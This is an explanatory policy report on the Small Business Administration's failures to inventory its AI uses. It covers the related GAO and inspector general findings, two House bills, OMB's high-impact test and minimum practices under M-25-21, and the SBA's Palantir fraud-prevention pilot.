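The security evaluation raises a similar doubt, because the SBA had security policies but did not consistently follow them. It could finish its AI charter, strategy and generative AI policy and then fail to follow those too. The inspector general seems to have anticipated this in places, asking the SBA to follow its inventory process as well as create it, and to convene the board as well as finish its charter.

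### Would a board slow the SBA down?

A committee with members from nine or more fields could easily become a bottleneck, especially if it had to approve every tool. Federal agencies already adopt new technology slowly. Officials at one agency told GAO that the process for authorizing technology, including commercial AI tools, was very complex. The SBA is also small, and the officials who would sit on its board have other jobs.

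OMB shares this concern, and M-25-21 gives the SBA several ways to keep the board from causing delay. It does not require the board to approve individual uses. It tells agencies to let trained officials accept risks at "the lowest appropriate level", match safeguards to the likely risk, and streamline approvals for similar uses. The board could set the rules, hear disputes and look closely at a few serious cases, such as the fraud pilot. Program staff could then try an AI tool for sorting IT help requests without waiting for the deputy administrator.

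A board might even speed up approvals. One of GAO's experts said that authorizing officials ask for different information because agencies lack standard requirements for AI tools, and that decentralized decisions can slow the process further. A board that agreed on one set of requirements would spare staff from negotiating with each office separately. The evidence for this is an expert's opinion rather than a measured effect, and the board would save time only if it replaced some of the existing steps instead of adding another.

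The SBA's experience suggests that weak governance can delay the use of AI. In March 2025, the agency paused all its AI uses until managers had reviewed them and updated its AI policies. In April 2026, the policies were still unfinished and the pause still applied to everything except the early pilots. An active board could have pushed the SBA to finish the review and decide which paused tools to bring back.

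## What had GAO and Congress already objected to?

A senator complained in May 2024 that the SBA had failed to list its uses of AI. GAO made the same complaint in March 2025 and May 2026, before the inspector general repeated it in September 2026. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would require the SBA to report to Congress on its AI every year. The critics' best evidence was an anti-fraud tool based on machine learning, a kind of AI that learns patterns from data. The SBA adopted the tool in 2021 and never put it in a public inventory, even while advertising its use of AI in press releases.

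### What GAO examined in 2026

Only about two of the 18 pages in GAO's May 2026 report, GAO-26-107828, cover the SBA's inventories. Two Democrats on the House Small Business Committee, Nydia Velázquez and Hillary Scholten, had asked GAO to look at how AI might help with federal contracting and research awards for small businesses. GAO started work in September 2024, when Joe Biden was president, so the request was not aimed at the Trump administration.

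To study the possible uses of AI, GAO searched the research literature and found 316 studies, of which 52 were relevant. It interviewed officials at the SBA and at four other agencies with relevant experience, including the Army and the National Science Foundation. It also convened a panel of 11 experts, chosen from 49 candidates, on July 31 and August 4, 2025. The panel thought AI could save staff time on tasks such as researching suppliers and checking proposals, if people reviewed the results. One panelist headed AI adoption for governments at OpenAI and another worked in Intel's public sector sales group, so at least two had a commercial interest in agencies buying AI.

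The finding on inventories did not depend on the panel, so that interest is no reason to doubt it. GAO compared the SBA's actions and documents with the law and OMB's guidance, examined an unpublished SBA list of AI uses, and asked officials to explain the gaps. This was a performance audit under the Yellow Book, a more formal process than the inspector general's advisory, but GAO did not test any of the SBA's AI tools either.

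GAO concluded that the SBA had "not consistently met requirements" for reporting its AI uses, and officials acknowledged that they had no policies or procedures for meeting them. GAO's one recommendation was that the SBA's administrator ensure that the Chief Information Officer sets up policies and procedures for the AI inventory, defines who is responsible for what, and documents key decisions and how the agency carries out the procedures. The SBA agreed, but GAO still listed the recommendation as open in May 2026.

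### 2021 to 2023: the fraud tool that the SBA did not count

The SBA adopted the machine-learning tool for the Paycheck Protection Program, under which it forgave pandemic loans to businesses that met certain conditions, such as spending the money on payroll and other eligible costs. The tool was designed to use historical data to estimate the fraud risk of each forgiveness application and to clear low-risk applications automatically. If it wrongly rated a fraudulent application as low-risk, the SBA could forgive the loan without a person reviewing it.

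The tool was part of an antifraud process that GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) describes in four steps. The SBA screened applications against databases, used data analysis to examine anything odd, had people review suspicious files, and referred likely fraud to the inspector general. Machine learning helped with the second step. It ranked loans for human review using existing flags rather than looking for new patterns of fraud, which made complex schemes harder to catch, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The SBA had already approved over $525 billion of the program's eventual $800 billion in loans by the time all four steps were in place.

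None of this appeared in an inventory. SBA officials told GAO that from 2021 through 2023 they believed the agency had no AI uses that it needed to report publicly. That mistake affected government-wide figures because GAO relied on what agencies reported. GAO's December 2023 review covered AI at 23 agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses and three reported none. The Hill, a newspaper that covers Congress, named the three as the SBA, the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

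Senator Joni Ernst, then the top Republican on the Senate Small Business Committee, noticed the contradiction by reading the SBA's press releases and wrote to the agency on May 9, 2024. The committee's *Ernst Exposes SBA's Lack of IT Security as the Agency Pursues AI* shows that her letter was mainly about a $22 million technology fund and weak IT security. She also accused the SBA in the letter of breaking the 2020 executive order on AI inventories.

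Ernst had good evidence. In May 2023 the SBA announced that from August 1 it would use AI tools to check every loan for fraud before approval in its 7(a) program and its 504 program, which finances property and equipment. In June 2023 it said that "first-of-its-kind artificial intelligence" had helped block millions of improper applications for pandemic relief. Yet the SBA's inventory showed no uses of AI at the time of Ernst's letter, according to FedScoop's *Ernst seeks information about SBA's artificial intelligence use cases, IT work*. The SBA confirmed to FedScoop that it had received the letter but did not comment further.

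The SBA has given GAO two different explanations for leaving out the fraud tool. During the audit that ended in March 2025, officials said the agency had "never had any AI use cases" and the tool was not AI. That explanation fails because federal law defines machine learning as an application of AI. By 2026, officials were saying they had looked for AI only inside the Office of the Chief Information Officer.

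The second explanation is easier to believe. A contractor that reviewed loans for the SBA was mainly responsible for developing the four-step process, and the technology office may not have thought of the contractor's software as its own. This doesn't excuse the omission, because the executive order covered AI that contractors developed for agencies, and the technology office could have found the tool in the press releases, as Ernst did.

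The SBA may have omitted more than the fraud tool, since GAO says the agency failed to report "at least one" use. The checks on 7(a) and 504 loans could be another omission, if the SBA carried them out as announced. GAO also mentions GovCon Match, a public SBA tool that used machine learning to match small businesses with agencies seeking particular goods or services. GAO does not give dates for the tool, so it is unclear whether it belonged in an inventory for these years.

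### 2024: a list of 21 uses that the SBA did not publish

In 2024 the SBA introduced a central form for reporting AI anywhere in the agency and compiled an internal list of 21 uses at various stages of adoption. About a year earlier, it had reported no AI. Some of the increase may have come from new projects, but much of it probably came from looking outside the technology office for the first time.

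In a notice dated December 9, 2024, on its *AI inventory* (2024) web page, the SBA promised to publish an inventory by the end of the month, but it did not publish one. Officials later told GAO that they could not say why, whether the agency had sent the inventory to OMB as required, or whether any SBA policy had governed the process. The staff responsible had left, and nobody had documented the key decisions.

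The change of president on January 20, 2025 may help explain why the SBA did not publish the list afterward, but the agency had already missed its own deadline three weeks earlier.

The list is also hard to reconcile with the officials' statement that the SBA had never had any AI uses. They made that statement during an audit that ran from January 2024 to March 2025, possibly before the list existed. Or GAO may have spoken to people in the loan programs who did not know about the technology office's list. In either case, senior staff were answering an auditor's questions about AI without reliable records.

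The missed publication may also have kept the SBA's earlier AI uses out of its next inventory. OMB requires agencies to list retired uses in their next inventory, but it defines a retired use as one that the agency reported in the previous year's inventory. An agency that never reported a use could argue that it doesn't have to list that use as retired. All seven entries in the SBA's 2025 inventory have 2025 operational dates, which suggests that the 21 earlier uses, which GAO does not name, were left out and have never been publicly listed.

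### 2025: the pause

In March 2025 the SBA paused all its uses of AI. Officials told GAO they wanted to check the uses against recent executive orders and any new priorities of the Chief Information Officer. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* notes that this post had changed hands several times in the administration's first months. Officials said that by then each of the 21 listed uses had been decommissioned or paused, or had never gone into service.

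Pausing tools that nobody has properly reviewed is a reasonable precaution. But the SBA still had a duty to report during the pause, because OMB wants inventories to include pilots and projects still in development. Later that year, the SBA also started its seven pilots and pre-pilots, which GAO describes as exceptions to the pause.

There may have been other exceptions. Alongside its full inventory, the SBA published a consolidated one with estimated license counts for categories of AI used across the agency, according to SBA's *AI inventory* (2026). OMB lets agencies report 20 common uses of commercial AI this way, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports, transcribing meetings and generating code. The license counts suggest that some SBA employees had access to such tools, which does not fit easily with a pause on all AI.

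The pause may have covered only tools the SBA had built or bought for particular programs, or employees may have had licenses they were not supposed to use. If employees used commercial chatbots during the pause, they did so without a generative AI policy.

### March 2026: the first inventory

In September 2025, SBA officials told GAO that they intended to meet OMB's deadline for the 2025 inventory. OMB then moved the publication deadline to January 28, 2026, because of a 43-day government shutdown, FedScoop reported. The SBA posted its inventory on March 12, 43 days after the new deadline.

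The inventory lists seven uses. They appear to be the IT operations and cybersecurity projects that officials described to GAO, since the starting dates match. Officials said none of them was close to full implementation.

Officials also told GAO about a pilot to test whether AI could report fraud using certain SBA program data. This is probably the fraud pilot that the inspector general later found missing from the inventory. If so, the SBA had at least eight AI projects under way during the pause, and its inventory omitted the one most likely to affect borrowers.

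### Why a missing inventory matters

GAO gives several reasons why an agency should publish an inventory of its AI uses, even if it uses AI well. Congress wanted agencies to share their inventories with each other, the public and companies that hope to sell to the government. Inventories also help Congress oversee agencies' use of AI. GAO's 2025 report added that the reporting rules were meant to keep agencies from using AI irresponsibly, which could worsen problems such as fraud, discrimination and disinformation.

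GovCon Match shows how sharing could help. GAO interviewed four agencies' small business contracting offices, and none of them used AI. Officials at two said they would like to try it for market research, which includes finding small businesses that could fill a contract. The SBA had already run GovCon Match, which did something similar. The other agencies could have learned from an inventory entry what the tool did and whom to contact. They might have reused some of the work or learned why the SBA no longer offered the tool.

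GAO's other argument is that, under federal internal control standards, managers should assign responsibilities and document how a process works so that the knowledge is not lost when a few people leave. The SBA's experience strongly supports this, since by 2026 the agency could not reconstruct decisions it had made in 2024, less than two years earlier.

GAO offers less evidence of actual harm. It does not identify a borrower who suffered because a tool was missing from the inventory, or an agency that paid for software it could have borrowed from the SBA. It bases its argument on the law's purposes and the SBA's weak controls. That is enough to justify recommending that the SBA write down some procedures, which should take little effort.

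### What an inventory cannot show

Even a complete inventory would leave large gaps, because OMB's form does not cover error rates, costs or the number of people affected. Agencies use the form to report what problem a tool is supposed to solve, what it produces, when it started, who supplied it, what data went into it and whether it involves personal information. They must also list any demographic variables the tool explicitly uses. This information is useful, particularly for a tool used to detect fraud.

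The questions about safeguards apply only to uses that are both fully deployed and high-impact. For those, an agency must say whether it has tested the tool, assessed its impact, arranged an independent review and set up an appeal process, among other things. Most answers are multiple choice, so an agency can truthfully report that it tested a tool without saying how well the tool performed. The SBA did not have to answer these questions for its seven uses because they were all at an early stage.

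During the House debate in June 2026, Representative Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, described a chatbot that New York City launched in 2023 to answer questions about running a small business (Congressional Record, 2026). A news investigation found that it consistently urged users to break the law, and the mayor later shut it down, calling it "unusable." A form like OMB's could have accurately described the chatbot's purpose, supplier and starting date without revealing that its advice was bad.

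An inventory also depends on the agency's honesty and diligence. OMB tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. They can withhold information that the law exempts from disclosure, but they cannot withhold a use to avoid embarrassment or to hide inefficiency or violations of the law. A reader cannot tell from a blank inventory whether an agency has no AI, has not looked for it or has lawfully withheld it. The SBA's inventory was wrong for three years before a GAO audit established that it should have included the fraud tool.

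### H.R. 8881: a yearly report to Congress

The House has considered two bills on the subject. H.R. 8881, the SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026, has advanced further. Brad Finstad, a Minnesota Republican, and George Latimer, a New York Democrat, introduced it on May 19, 2026, about two weeks after GAO's report. The House Small Business Committee approved it 23–0 the next day, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us's *SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act of 2026* (2026).

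The bill would require the SBA's administrator to report to the House and Senate small business committees within 90 days of its becoming law, and every year after that. Each report would have to cover the SBA's use of AI and machine learning, the benefits and risks, including the risk that AI gets in the way of the agency's operations, and what the administrator can do to manage them. On the last point, the administrator would have to explain how the SBA can:

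- keep people involved in important decisions that AI informs
- work out which tasks AI can and cannot do reliably
- choose the right tool for a task
- decide whether a tool meets a real need and is worth adopting

The administrator would also have to brief the committees within 30 days of submitting each report. The bill names machine learning and uses the definition in federal law, which would make it hard for the SBA to repeat its claim that the fraud tool was not AI.

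Members presented the bill as modest. FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA* reported that, in committee, Finstad called it a "commonsense oversight measure" and Latimer raised questions about accuracy and data privacy. On the House floor, Finstad said the bill would neither require the SBA to use AI nor prohibit innovation. The committee's Republican chair, Roger Williams, wanted the SBA to use AI to detect fraud and improper payments, with human judgment and oversight.

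The House passed the bill on June 23, 2026 without a recorded vote. It used suspension of the rules, a procedure the House mostly uses for uncontroversial bills, which limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. Nobody spoke against the bill.

In *Finstad Applauds House Passage of His Legislation*, a press release his office issued that day, Rep. Brad Finstad looked forward to "its passage in the Senate." As of December 2026, House passage is the last confirmed step.

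### H.R. 8664: carrying out GAO's recommendation

Scholten introduced the other bill, H.R. 8664, on May 4, the day GAO published the report Scholten had requested. The bill would require the administrator, acting through the Chief Information Officer, to do what GAO recommended. Within 45 days of enactment, the SBA would have to send both small business committees a plan for policies and procedures on disclosing its AI. According to the bill's text, the plan would have to define who collects, summarizes and publishes the agency's AI uses, provide for documenting key decisions, and give a timeline for each action.

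The 45-day deadline applies only to the plan. The SBA would choose the dates for carrying it out, so a slow timeline could satisfy the bill, but the committees would have dates to hold the agency to.

Scholten has described the bill more broadly than its text supports, since it would not require the SBA to adopt any AI tools. *Rep. Scholten Leads Effort to Improve Small Business Administration's AI Usage* (Office of Rep. Hillary Scholten, 2026) presents the bill as a way to improve how the SBA uses AI in contracting and research programs, and says the agency should use AI to reduce backlogs and streamline applications. GAO's report discusses similar ideas, but its only recommendation is about the inventory.

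Scholten was the only sponsor of H.R. 8664 when she introduced it, and its last confirmed step is its referral to the House Small Business Committee that same day. H.R. 8881 had sponsors from both parties, which may help explain why the committee, under a Republican chair, took it up so quickly. Scholten, a Democrat, had led two other AI bills with Republican colleagues that the House passed in January, so her party alone was not an obstacle.

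Each bill expires unless both the House and Senate pass it before the current Congress, the 119th, ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Supporters could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and start again in committee. The House has already passed H.R. 8881 and would have to pass it again. GAO's recommendation would still stand, because it does not depend on either bill.

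### What would a yearly report add?

H.R. 8881 overlaps with the inventory, but the two would serve different purposes.

| | Existing AI inventory | Yearly report under H.R. 8881 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | OMB and the public | House and Senate small business committees |
| Detail | Separate entries, except for common commercial uses | Mostly left to the SBA |
| Risks | Questions mainly for deployed high-impact uses | Risks of AI across the SBA's work |
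| Reliability | No question about error rates | How to identify tasks that AI can and cannot do reliably |
| Follow-up | A contact address for questions | A briefing within 30 days |
| Requirement after 2027 | OMB guidance, unless Congress renews the law | Law with no end date |

The most valuable addition is probably the briefing. Unlike a form, it lets members ask follow-up questions, which officials must answer or decline to answer in front of the committee. If the SBA had briefed Congress in 2023, a member could have cited the press release about "first-of-its-kind artificial intelligence" and asked why the inventory was empty. Ernst asked much the same question in a letter a year later, and the inventory stayed unpublished for almost two more years. A briefing is harder to ignore than a letter, though it might not have led to a better result.

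The report would also cover risks that the inventory largely skips. OMB's form lets agencies skip the detailed questions about a pilot's safeguards until it is fully deployed. H.R. 8881 has no such threshold, so the SBA would have to discuss the risks of its AI even while every project was a pilot. This would be useful for the fraud pilot because a mistake could matter long before the tool is finished.

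The bill requires less than some of its supporters suggested. Williams told the House that the SBA would have to explain how it "maintains human involvement" in decisions assisted by AI, but the bill requires only an explanation of how the administrator "can" retain it. The SBA could comply by describing good practice in general, without saying who reviewed which loans or whether the reviewers ever disagreed with the AI. The bill also doesn't require the SBA to include test results or error rates, or to publish the report. Unless the committees released the report, borrowers might learn less from it than from the inventory.

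The proposed annual report could also take time away from required documents the SBA has not finished. The SBA already owes OMB an inventory, a compliance plan and an AI strategy, and the strategy has to cover some of the same topics as the proposed report. The SBA could limit the extra work by basing the report on its strategy and inventory, but it would have to finish the strategy and fix the inventory first.

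For that reason H.R. 8664, the less successful bill, deals with the more basic problem. The officials who left the fraud tool out of the inventory for 2021 through 2023 said they had not looked for AI outside their own office, so they would have left it out of a report to Congress too. A yearly report will be reliable only if someone at the SBA is responsible for asking every office what AI it uses and recording the answers. The SBA can assign that job without a new law, and has already agreed to do so in its replies to both GAO and the inspector general.

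## When does an AI use count as high-impact, and what must follow?

The SBA and its inspector general disagree about whether the pandemic-loan fraud pilot is high-impact. M-25-21 sets out a test for high-impact use and seven minimum practices that an agency must follow for any use that meets the test, unless an exemption applies.

### The test

An official applying the test first asks whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for something the agency decides or does. OMB does not define the phrase, but the word "a" suggests that a decision can have more than one principal basis, so an AI score could count even if the official also looked at other evidence. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a sensitive field without being high-impact, if no decision really rests on its output. For example, software that turns scanned tax returns into searchable text might be used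 in every loan decision without being the reason for any of them.

If a decision does rest on the output, the official asks whether it has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six areas:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
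- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including high-value property and sensitive or classified information

The first three areas cover any "individual or entity", so an effect on either a small business or its owner counts.

The official also checks the use against 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis, traffic control, and identifying criminal suspects. The category that matters most to the SBA covers applications for critical federal services and benefits, including loans. It also covers continued eligibility for benefits, the detection of fraud against government services, and penalties in benefit programs. A use outside the 15 categories can still be high-impact.

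OMB weakens the presumption by limiting it to AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision. Read literally, this leaves an official who thinks the AI is not a principal basis with nothing to rebut. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the August guidance from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), is stricter. It presumes from the start that résumé screening is high-impact, and an agency that disagrees must document why the AI is not a principal basis. OPM's reading fits M-25-21 better, since OMB would hardly require written notice from officials who had nothing to rebut.

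### Does human review take a use out of the class?

OMB says that an AI use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight" of the decision, so human review alone does not take a use out of that category.

OPM calls the test "functional, not formal", meaning that the agency has to identify what actually justifies the decision. The AI is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the underlying record, weighs it against the rules and reaches an independent conclusion, because the record then justifies the decision. The AI is a principal basis if the official approves whatever it suggests, regardless of who signs the form. OPM urges particular care with recommendations against an applicant. When the official's written reasons merely restate the AI's, the agency should treat the use as high-impact.

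OPM also wants officials to be able to trace each score to criteria the agency has adopted and to the applicant's own answers. If the official cannot see how the tool produced a score, the score is probably a principal basis for the decision, even if the official certifies it.

OPM wrote this guidance in consultation with OMB, but it covers only hiring and is not an official OMB determination. It is still a useful guide for lending because the same phrase in M-25-21 applies to both hiring and lending.

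### How an agency can rebut the presumption

An "appropriate agency official" can decide that a use in one of the 15 categories does not meet the definition, but must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can reverse the decision and must give it to OMB on request, although the table at the end of M-25-21 includes an instruction to report such determinations every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as the law allows, or state publicly that it has made no such determinations.

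Outsiders can challenge the summary. But if an agency writes that "a loan officer independently reviews every score", a borrower cannot easily find out how long each review takes or how often officers disagree with the tool.

An agency uses a determination to say that the minimum practices do not apply to its tool. If it accepts that they apply but wants to skip one or more of them, it asks for a waiver. OPM tells agencies to prepare the two as separate documents.

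### An example: a loan score and a chatbot

Suppose the SBA bought a tool that reads disaster loan applications and scores each from 0 to 100 on how likely the borrower is to repay. A loan officer makes every final decision. Officers handle 60 applications in an eight-hour day, and they decline almost everyone who scores below 40.

The tool's output is a score, and the decision is whether to lend. Officers have eight minutes for each application and decline nearly all low scorers, so they are probably relying on the score. That makes it a principal basis for the decision, even though a person signs each one. The decision also affects access to credit, and loans are among the categories OMB presumes to be high-impact, so the tool is high-impact.

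If officers read the tax returns, compare the applicant's cash flow with the lending rules, and write reasons that cite those documents, then by OPM's reasoning the score would probably not be a principal basis for the decision. The SBA would still have to document why. It could test the score's influence by having some officers decide a sample of applications without seeing it. If their decisions differed a lot from those of officers who saw the score, it would be influencing decisions more than the written reasons suggested.

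A tool that only decides which applications officers read first is harder to classify. Nobody is denied a loan because of the ranking, but a business damaged by a hurricane might close while it waits. OPM recognizes that delaying a final job offer can affect access to employment, and a long delay to a disaster loan could similarly affect access to credit.

A chatbot that answers general questions, such as which documents a disaster loan requires, is not high-impact because the SBA does not base any decisions on its answers. It would be high-impact if it screened people before letting them apply, since OMB's category includes the "ability to apply" for critical services.

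A chatbot that isn't high-impact can still do harm. If it wrongly tells a business owner that the business is ineligible, the owner may never apply. The New York City chatbot that urged business owners to break the law might not have been high-impact under OMB's test either. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* warns that the focus on high-impact systems could reduce visibility into uses below the threshold that still carry legal or operational risk.

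### The seven minimum practices

The table shows what the practices would involve for the loan-scoring tool. The right-hand column gives illustrations, not OMB's instructions.

| Practice | What OMB requires | Loan-scoring example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks | Score old applications and compare the scores with what borrowers repaid |
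| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, likely effects and costs, with an independent review | Explain why the tool improves on the current process and who might lose out |
| Monitoring | Test and review the AI periodically, where feasible, for poor performance and possible legal violations | Check whether scores still predict repayment after a different kind of disaster |
| Operator training | Train staff to interpret this particular tool and manage its risks | Teach officers what a score of 40 means and when to distrust it |
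| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, with a fail-safe when practicable | Let officers process applications without the tool if it malfunctions |
| Appeals | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Have another officer reconsider a declined application |
| Public feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Ask borrowers and loan officers about errors they have noticed |

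An agency must test a tool it buys even if it lacks access to the code or training data. For instance, it can submit made-up applications and study the scores, or give the vendor test data and collect the results.

The impact assessment requires the most paperwork. It must compare the tool's expected benefits with the agency's existing process, describe where the data came from, consider effects on privacy and civil rights, and say when the agency will reassess the tool. An independent reviewer within the agency then looks for gaps. The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official must sign the assessment. The reviewer cannot block the tool, but the signature makes it harder for the official to claim later that nobody had raised a problem.

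None of the seven practices sets a maximum error rate. An agency could complete all of them and still use a tool that turns down many good borrowers, as long as an official judged the risk acceptable. Friedler and Selbst (2025) explain in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that OMB is unlikely to have experts in every field where agencies use AI, so it sets requirements whose completion it can check and leaves judgments about results mostly to the agencies.

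### Waivers, pilots and the duty to stop

Since April 2026, agencies have had to safely stop using high-impact AI that does not comply with the minimum practices. This duty applies only to the AI function, not the whole computer system around it. In the example, the SBA could switch off the score and keep taking applications.

A Chief AI Officer can waive a required practice after assessing the risks of the particular tool and its setting. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

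M-25-21 did not loosen the "unacceptable impediment" standard, though the standard may well be too loose. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, gave the same two grounds in the same words, so Langevin is wrong to describe the standard as more permissive than the one under President Biden.

An agency can also give its Chief AI Officer broader power to waive its own rules. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers need no independent review from the privacy or civil rights offices and have no expiration date. The directive says waivers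 must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so formally they cannot override M-25-21. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center doubted that this would restrain the officer much, since a competent one could write a justification that explained away any conflict.

Pilots have a separate exemption. An agency can skip the minimum practices for a pilot if it meets four conditions:

- the pilot is limited in scale and duration
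- the Chief AI Officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally
- people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out "when possible", with enough notice to make an informed choice
- the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable

OMB sets no limit on how long a pilot can last or how many people it can include. If the SBA tried its loan score on 200 volunteers for three months and let them choose an ordinary review instead, the trial would probably qualify for the pilot exemption once the Chief AI Officer had certified it. A two-year project covering every disaster loan should not qualify, even if the SBA called it a pilot. A pilot that qualifies can still be high-impact, because the exemption only removes the obligation to apply all seven practices.

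### What changed from the 2024 classes

Friedler and Selbst conclude that the set of AI systems covered stayed largely the same when OMB merged M-24-10's "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" classes into one. Friedler contributed to M-24-10 as a White House official, so she might have an interest in stressing its lasting influence, but the texts mostly support this conclusion. The old and new definitions both depend on "principal basis" and cover similar subjects. Among other cuts, OMB dropped the environment as a separate area and removed election integrity and many uses in education from the presumed categories.

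The presumption changed more than the definition. In 2024, OMB presumed that a use in a listed category was rights-impacting if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The list included allocating loans, credit scoring and setting interest rates. A loan score that officers treated as one important factor among several would have been presumed rights-impacting. Under M-25-21, an official could argue that the presumption never applied because the same score was not a principal basis for the decision.

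Rebutting the presumption also became easier. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could do it, after a documented risk assessment, and had to report the decision and supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can decide and notify the Chief AI Officer. The final 2024 definition also required the AI's output to be a principal basis for a decision or action, so an agency could have reached the same result then, but it would have needed stronger evidence and a decision from a more senior official.

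Borrowers lost a protection when OMB dropped the notice requirements. M-24-10 required agencies to tell people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and gave "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as an example. Agencies could delay the notice during an active investigation. M-25-21 keeps appeals, but a borrower who does not know AI was involved may not know to question its output. Losing the right to opt out matters less in fraud cases, because M-24-10 already exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud.

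OMB also shortened the rules on discrimination. The 2024 memo told agencies to check whether a tool performed worse for some demographic groups, and to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias". The new memo tells them to look for possible violations of civil rights law and apply "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst note that some of the cuts may just be editing, since the memo shrank from about 14,700 words to 9,700. They think the changes to the discrimination rules were probably deliberate, because OMB removed the words "equity" and "bias" entirely.

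### Does "principal basis" leave agencies too much room?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) made this objection before M-25-21 existed. In *OMB Finalizes Long Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use*, its response to M-24-10, EPIC asked OMB to extend the safeguards beyond systems that are the principal basis for a decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology raised a similar concern about the hiring guidance, telling Alder that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" without an agency classifying it as high-impact. AI could summarize and assess a candidate and make a recommendation without the minimum practices applying. Anex-Ries still considered the guidance a generally positive step because it gave agencies clear instructions.

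OMB's own account of risk supports the critics. M-25-21's section on how AI can cause harm says that risks can arise even when AI "merely informs" a decision and a person oversees it. But the mandatory safeguards depend on the narrower question of whether the output is a principal basis for the decision.

Defenders of the narrower test argue that agencies were applying the high-impact label too broadly and missing out on useful tools. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Starr added that using AI to complement human judgment leads to better outcomes, though Alder's article cites no measurements for this. A stronger argument for a limit is that staff time is scarce. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, and full impact assessments for hundreds of minor tools would take staff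 away from the dangerous ones. Friedler and Selbst add that leaving decisions to agencies brings in people who know the field, such as health workers for medical AI.

Anex-Ries and OPM disagree less than they seem to, since both stress that a high-impact label does not ban a tool. The label means spending time on testing, documentation and the other safeguards, but an agency that already tests its tools and hears appeals would have less to add.

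OPM's conditions for avoiding the label are also demanding. An official who reads the whole application and reaches an independent conclusion may not save much time by using AI. If the SBA said that its loan score had cut review time by 80 percent but was not a principal basis for decisions, it would need to explain how both could be true. They could be if, for instance, the tool found the relevant page of a long tax return and the officer then read it, but this would be much less plausible if the officer mainly saw the score.

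Friedler and Selbst describe how Canada sorts AI systems into four levels instead of using a single cutoff. Agencies fill in a questionnaire about a system's purpose, stakes and capabilities, and the resulting risk score determines its level. Higher levels bring stricter requirements and need more senior approval, so an influential tool can get some safeguards without getting all of them. However, an agency can lower its total score by giving good answers about mitigation, even if one serious risk remains.

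The SBA could adopt part of this approach without waiting for OMB to change its memo, because M-25-21 encourages agencies to develop their own practices. Its process for identifying high-impact uses could require basic testing and human review for any tool that influences a loan decision, and reserve the full set of practices for tools that are a principal basis for the decision.

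## Was the pandemic-loan fraud pilot high-impact?

The pilot was probably high-impact if the SBA suspended borrowers, or planned to, mainly because the model had flagged their loans. OMB lists fraud detection among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, and a suspended borrower loses access to federal credit. SBA managers could still be right that the pilot wasn't high-impact if the model only suggested loans for people to investigate from scratch. It is unclear which case applies because the SBA has published too little about how its staff use the flags.

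### The Palantir contract

On January 5, 2026, the SBA signed a contract with Palantir Technologies, a data analytics company that works for many federal agencies. HigherGov (2026), a website that tracks government contracts, lists it as a fixed-price order for an "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". The contract was worth $300,000 and ran for 90 days, until April 4. The customer was the SBA's Office of the Chief Information Officer. The competition was open, but only Palantir bid.

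The SBA said little about the work at first. When a reporter asked, spokesperson Maggie Clemmons pointed to the agency's investigation of loan fraud in Minnesota and said it was "now expanding our investigations nationwide", according to FedScoop's *SBA turns to Palantir after Minnesota fraud allegations spark national probe*. The agency did not confirm whether other companies were helping.

Palantir sells fraud detection as part of its Foundry platform. According to FedScoop, Foundry combines separate datasets, tracks the steps of an investigation and sorts alerts by risk. With pandemic loans, such a tool could show that 20 businesses with different names had used the same bank account. Neither the contract record nor the SBA's later announcement mentions Foundry, so the agency may be using something else.

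In a July 14 press release announcing a "new phase", SBA (2026) said it was deploying Palantir's software against fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program and the COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans, and that this "formalizes" the pilot. The agency said the tools would analyze large datasets, flag anomalies, look for signs of coordinated schemes, speed up investigative leads and identify fraudulently obtained money "for further action".

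The release doesn't give a price, an end date or the number of loans to be searched. It also leaves more than three months after the contract's planned end unexplained. HigherGov shows no option to extend the contract, but SBA officials were still describing a fraud pilot to GAO in April. Either the work continued under another arrangement or the SBA stopped and restarted it.

The press connected Palantir to the advisory, though the inspector general may not have. The passages Bracken quotes from the advisory refer to a "model" without naming a supplier. Bracken then describes the Palantir contract and its expansion, but doesn't attribute the connection to the inspector general.

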